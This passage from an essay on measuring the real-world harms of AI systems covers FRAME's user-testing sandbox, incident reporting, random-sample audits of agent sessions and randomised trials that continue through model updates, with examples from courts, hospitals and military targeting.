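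FRAME's main tool is a testing sandbox. Thousands of remote participants work through realistic tasks with a commercial AI system, using it however they like. The software logs how many steps they take, whether they override the system's advice and whether they give up and return to their old method. Participants also describe what happened. Scripted programs run the same tasks without people, and the difference in results shows how much performance depends on the users. The British medical chatbots lost most of their value when people used them. A second part, the metrics hub, turns the results into indicators such as time spent correcting errors, so that organisations can compare systems without each building its own tests.

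The sandbox would fill a real need, but it doesn't yet answer the question about harm. Schwartz and Waters describe it as comparing people who use a system with scripts that use the same system. To show whether the system makes things better or worse, it would need a third group doing the same tasks without AI. Participants' own accounts can't replace that group. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers believed AI was speeding them up when it had slowed them by 19 percent on complex tasks. Coding tools have improved enormously since, but people's ability to judge their own speed probably hasn't. FRAME also uses harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous situations, so its findings about serious harm will be indirect. Virginia State University's web page, *FRAME*, lists aims and ways to take part but no results.

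In August 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own assessments of the effects of AI systems, including agents. Each organisation chooses what to measure, so a company could follow the method and never count harm to people outside the company.

#### Incident reports and independent counts

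Bengio and colleagues say a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to tell whether current safety practices reduce risk. The European Union, China and the United States have begun to introduce measures that include incident reporting, but these are too new to judge.

Incident reports can reveal a new kind of failure quickly, but they can't show how often failures occur per use. If reports about a chatbot double in a year while its use triples, harm per use may have fallen. Usually only the company knows how many people used it and for what. Regulators could fix this by requiring companies to publish usage totals by type of task alongside incidents. American crash reports for driverless cars also lack usage totals.

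Reports also miss every harm that nobody noticed or connected to the system. Reviewing a random sample avoids this. If independent reviewers checked 3,000 randomly chosen agent sessions and found no harm, they could be 95 percent confident that visible harm occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 such sessions. Khan and Gopal's survey in Iraq had the same advantage over complaints. Privacy is the main obstacle with chatbots, since reviewers would have to read people's conversations. Companies could ask users for consent, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse. Reviewers would also need to follow up with some users, because a transcript can't show whether a patient took the advice.

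### Speed, cost and uses that nobody can randomise

Developers reasonably object that models change too fast for trials. A two-year study of a chatbot may describe a product that no longer exists by the time the study is published, and Chicago's police dismissed RAND's evaluation on these grounds. A trial can continue through updates if the organisation permanently leaves a randomly chosen tenth of cases without the system and keeps comparing the two groups. A sudden rise in harm after a release then shows up in the comparison. With only a tenth of cases in the comparison group, the trial needs about 2.8 times as many cases in total as an even split would for the same certainty.

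That method suits common outcomes, such as wrong refunds or missed infections, which build up within days or weeks. The objection is much stronger for rare harms, because a new version may arrive before the old one has completed 30,000 uses. Evaluators can carry over some evidence from an earlier version, but they have to argue that the change was too small to matter. That judgment can be wrong, since the change to Waymo's software that led its cars to drive past school buses presumably looked minor.

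Some findings also still apply after the model is replaced. The Dane County trial was about whether judges pay attention to a score. That question would remain if the score improved, because the same judges would be using it. A trial is therefore more useful if it records why a system failed to help, not only a final number.

Software is cheaper to test than drugs, because a program can assign cases at random and the organisation often already records the outcomes. Dane County calculated every defendant's score and only had to choose at random which ones to show the judge. Epic and a few dozen of the hospitals that adopted its second sepsis model could have randomised the hospitals' starting dates and, for little more than the cost of the analysis, learned whether the alerts save lives. That test is no longer possible once every hospital has switched the system on.

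Trials of rare events are expensive, and a small police department can't run a useful one alone. Several departments could run one together, or many buyers could share the cost, as FRAME proposes. For a tool that suggests meeting times, a trial is probably a waste of money. For a tool that affects who goes to jail or which patients a nurse sees first, skipping the trial mainly shifts the risk to defendants and patients.

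It would be unethical to choose at random whom an air force bombs, or to withhold a treatment that doctors already know works. Even when researchers don't know which option is better, a trial needs rules for stopping early if one group does clearly worse. But there are usually still ethical ways to test a system. A military could run target-checking software silently on past strikes, as the Saudi hospitals ran their alert, and count how many known mistakes it would have caught. It could also give a random half of its proposed targets an independent review on top of every existing safeguard, and compare how many targets reviewers reject as civilian in each half.

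It could also investigate a random sample of strikes, whether or not anyone had complained. Examining one strike in 50, on the ground or with the best evidence available, would yield 300 cases from a campaign of 15,000 strikes. That is enough to tell a rate of one deadly strike in 157 from a rate of one in five, and commanders would not have to change how they choose targets.
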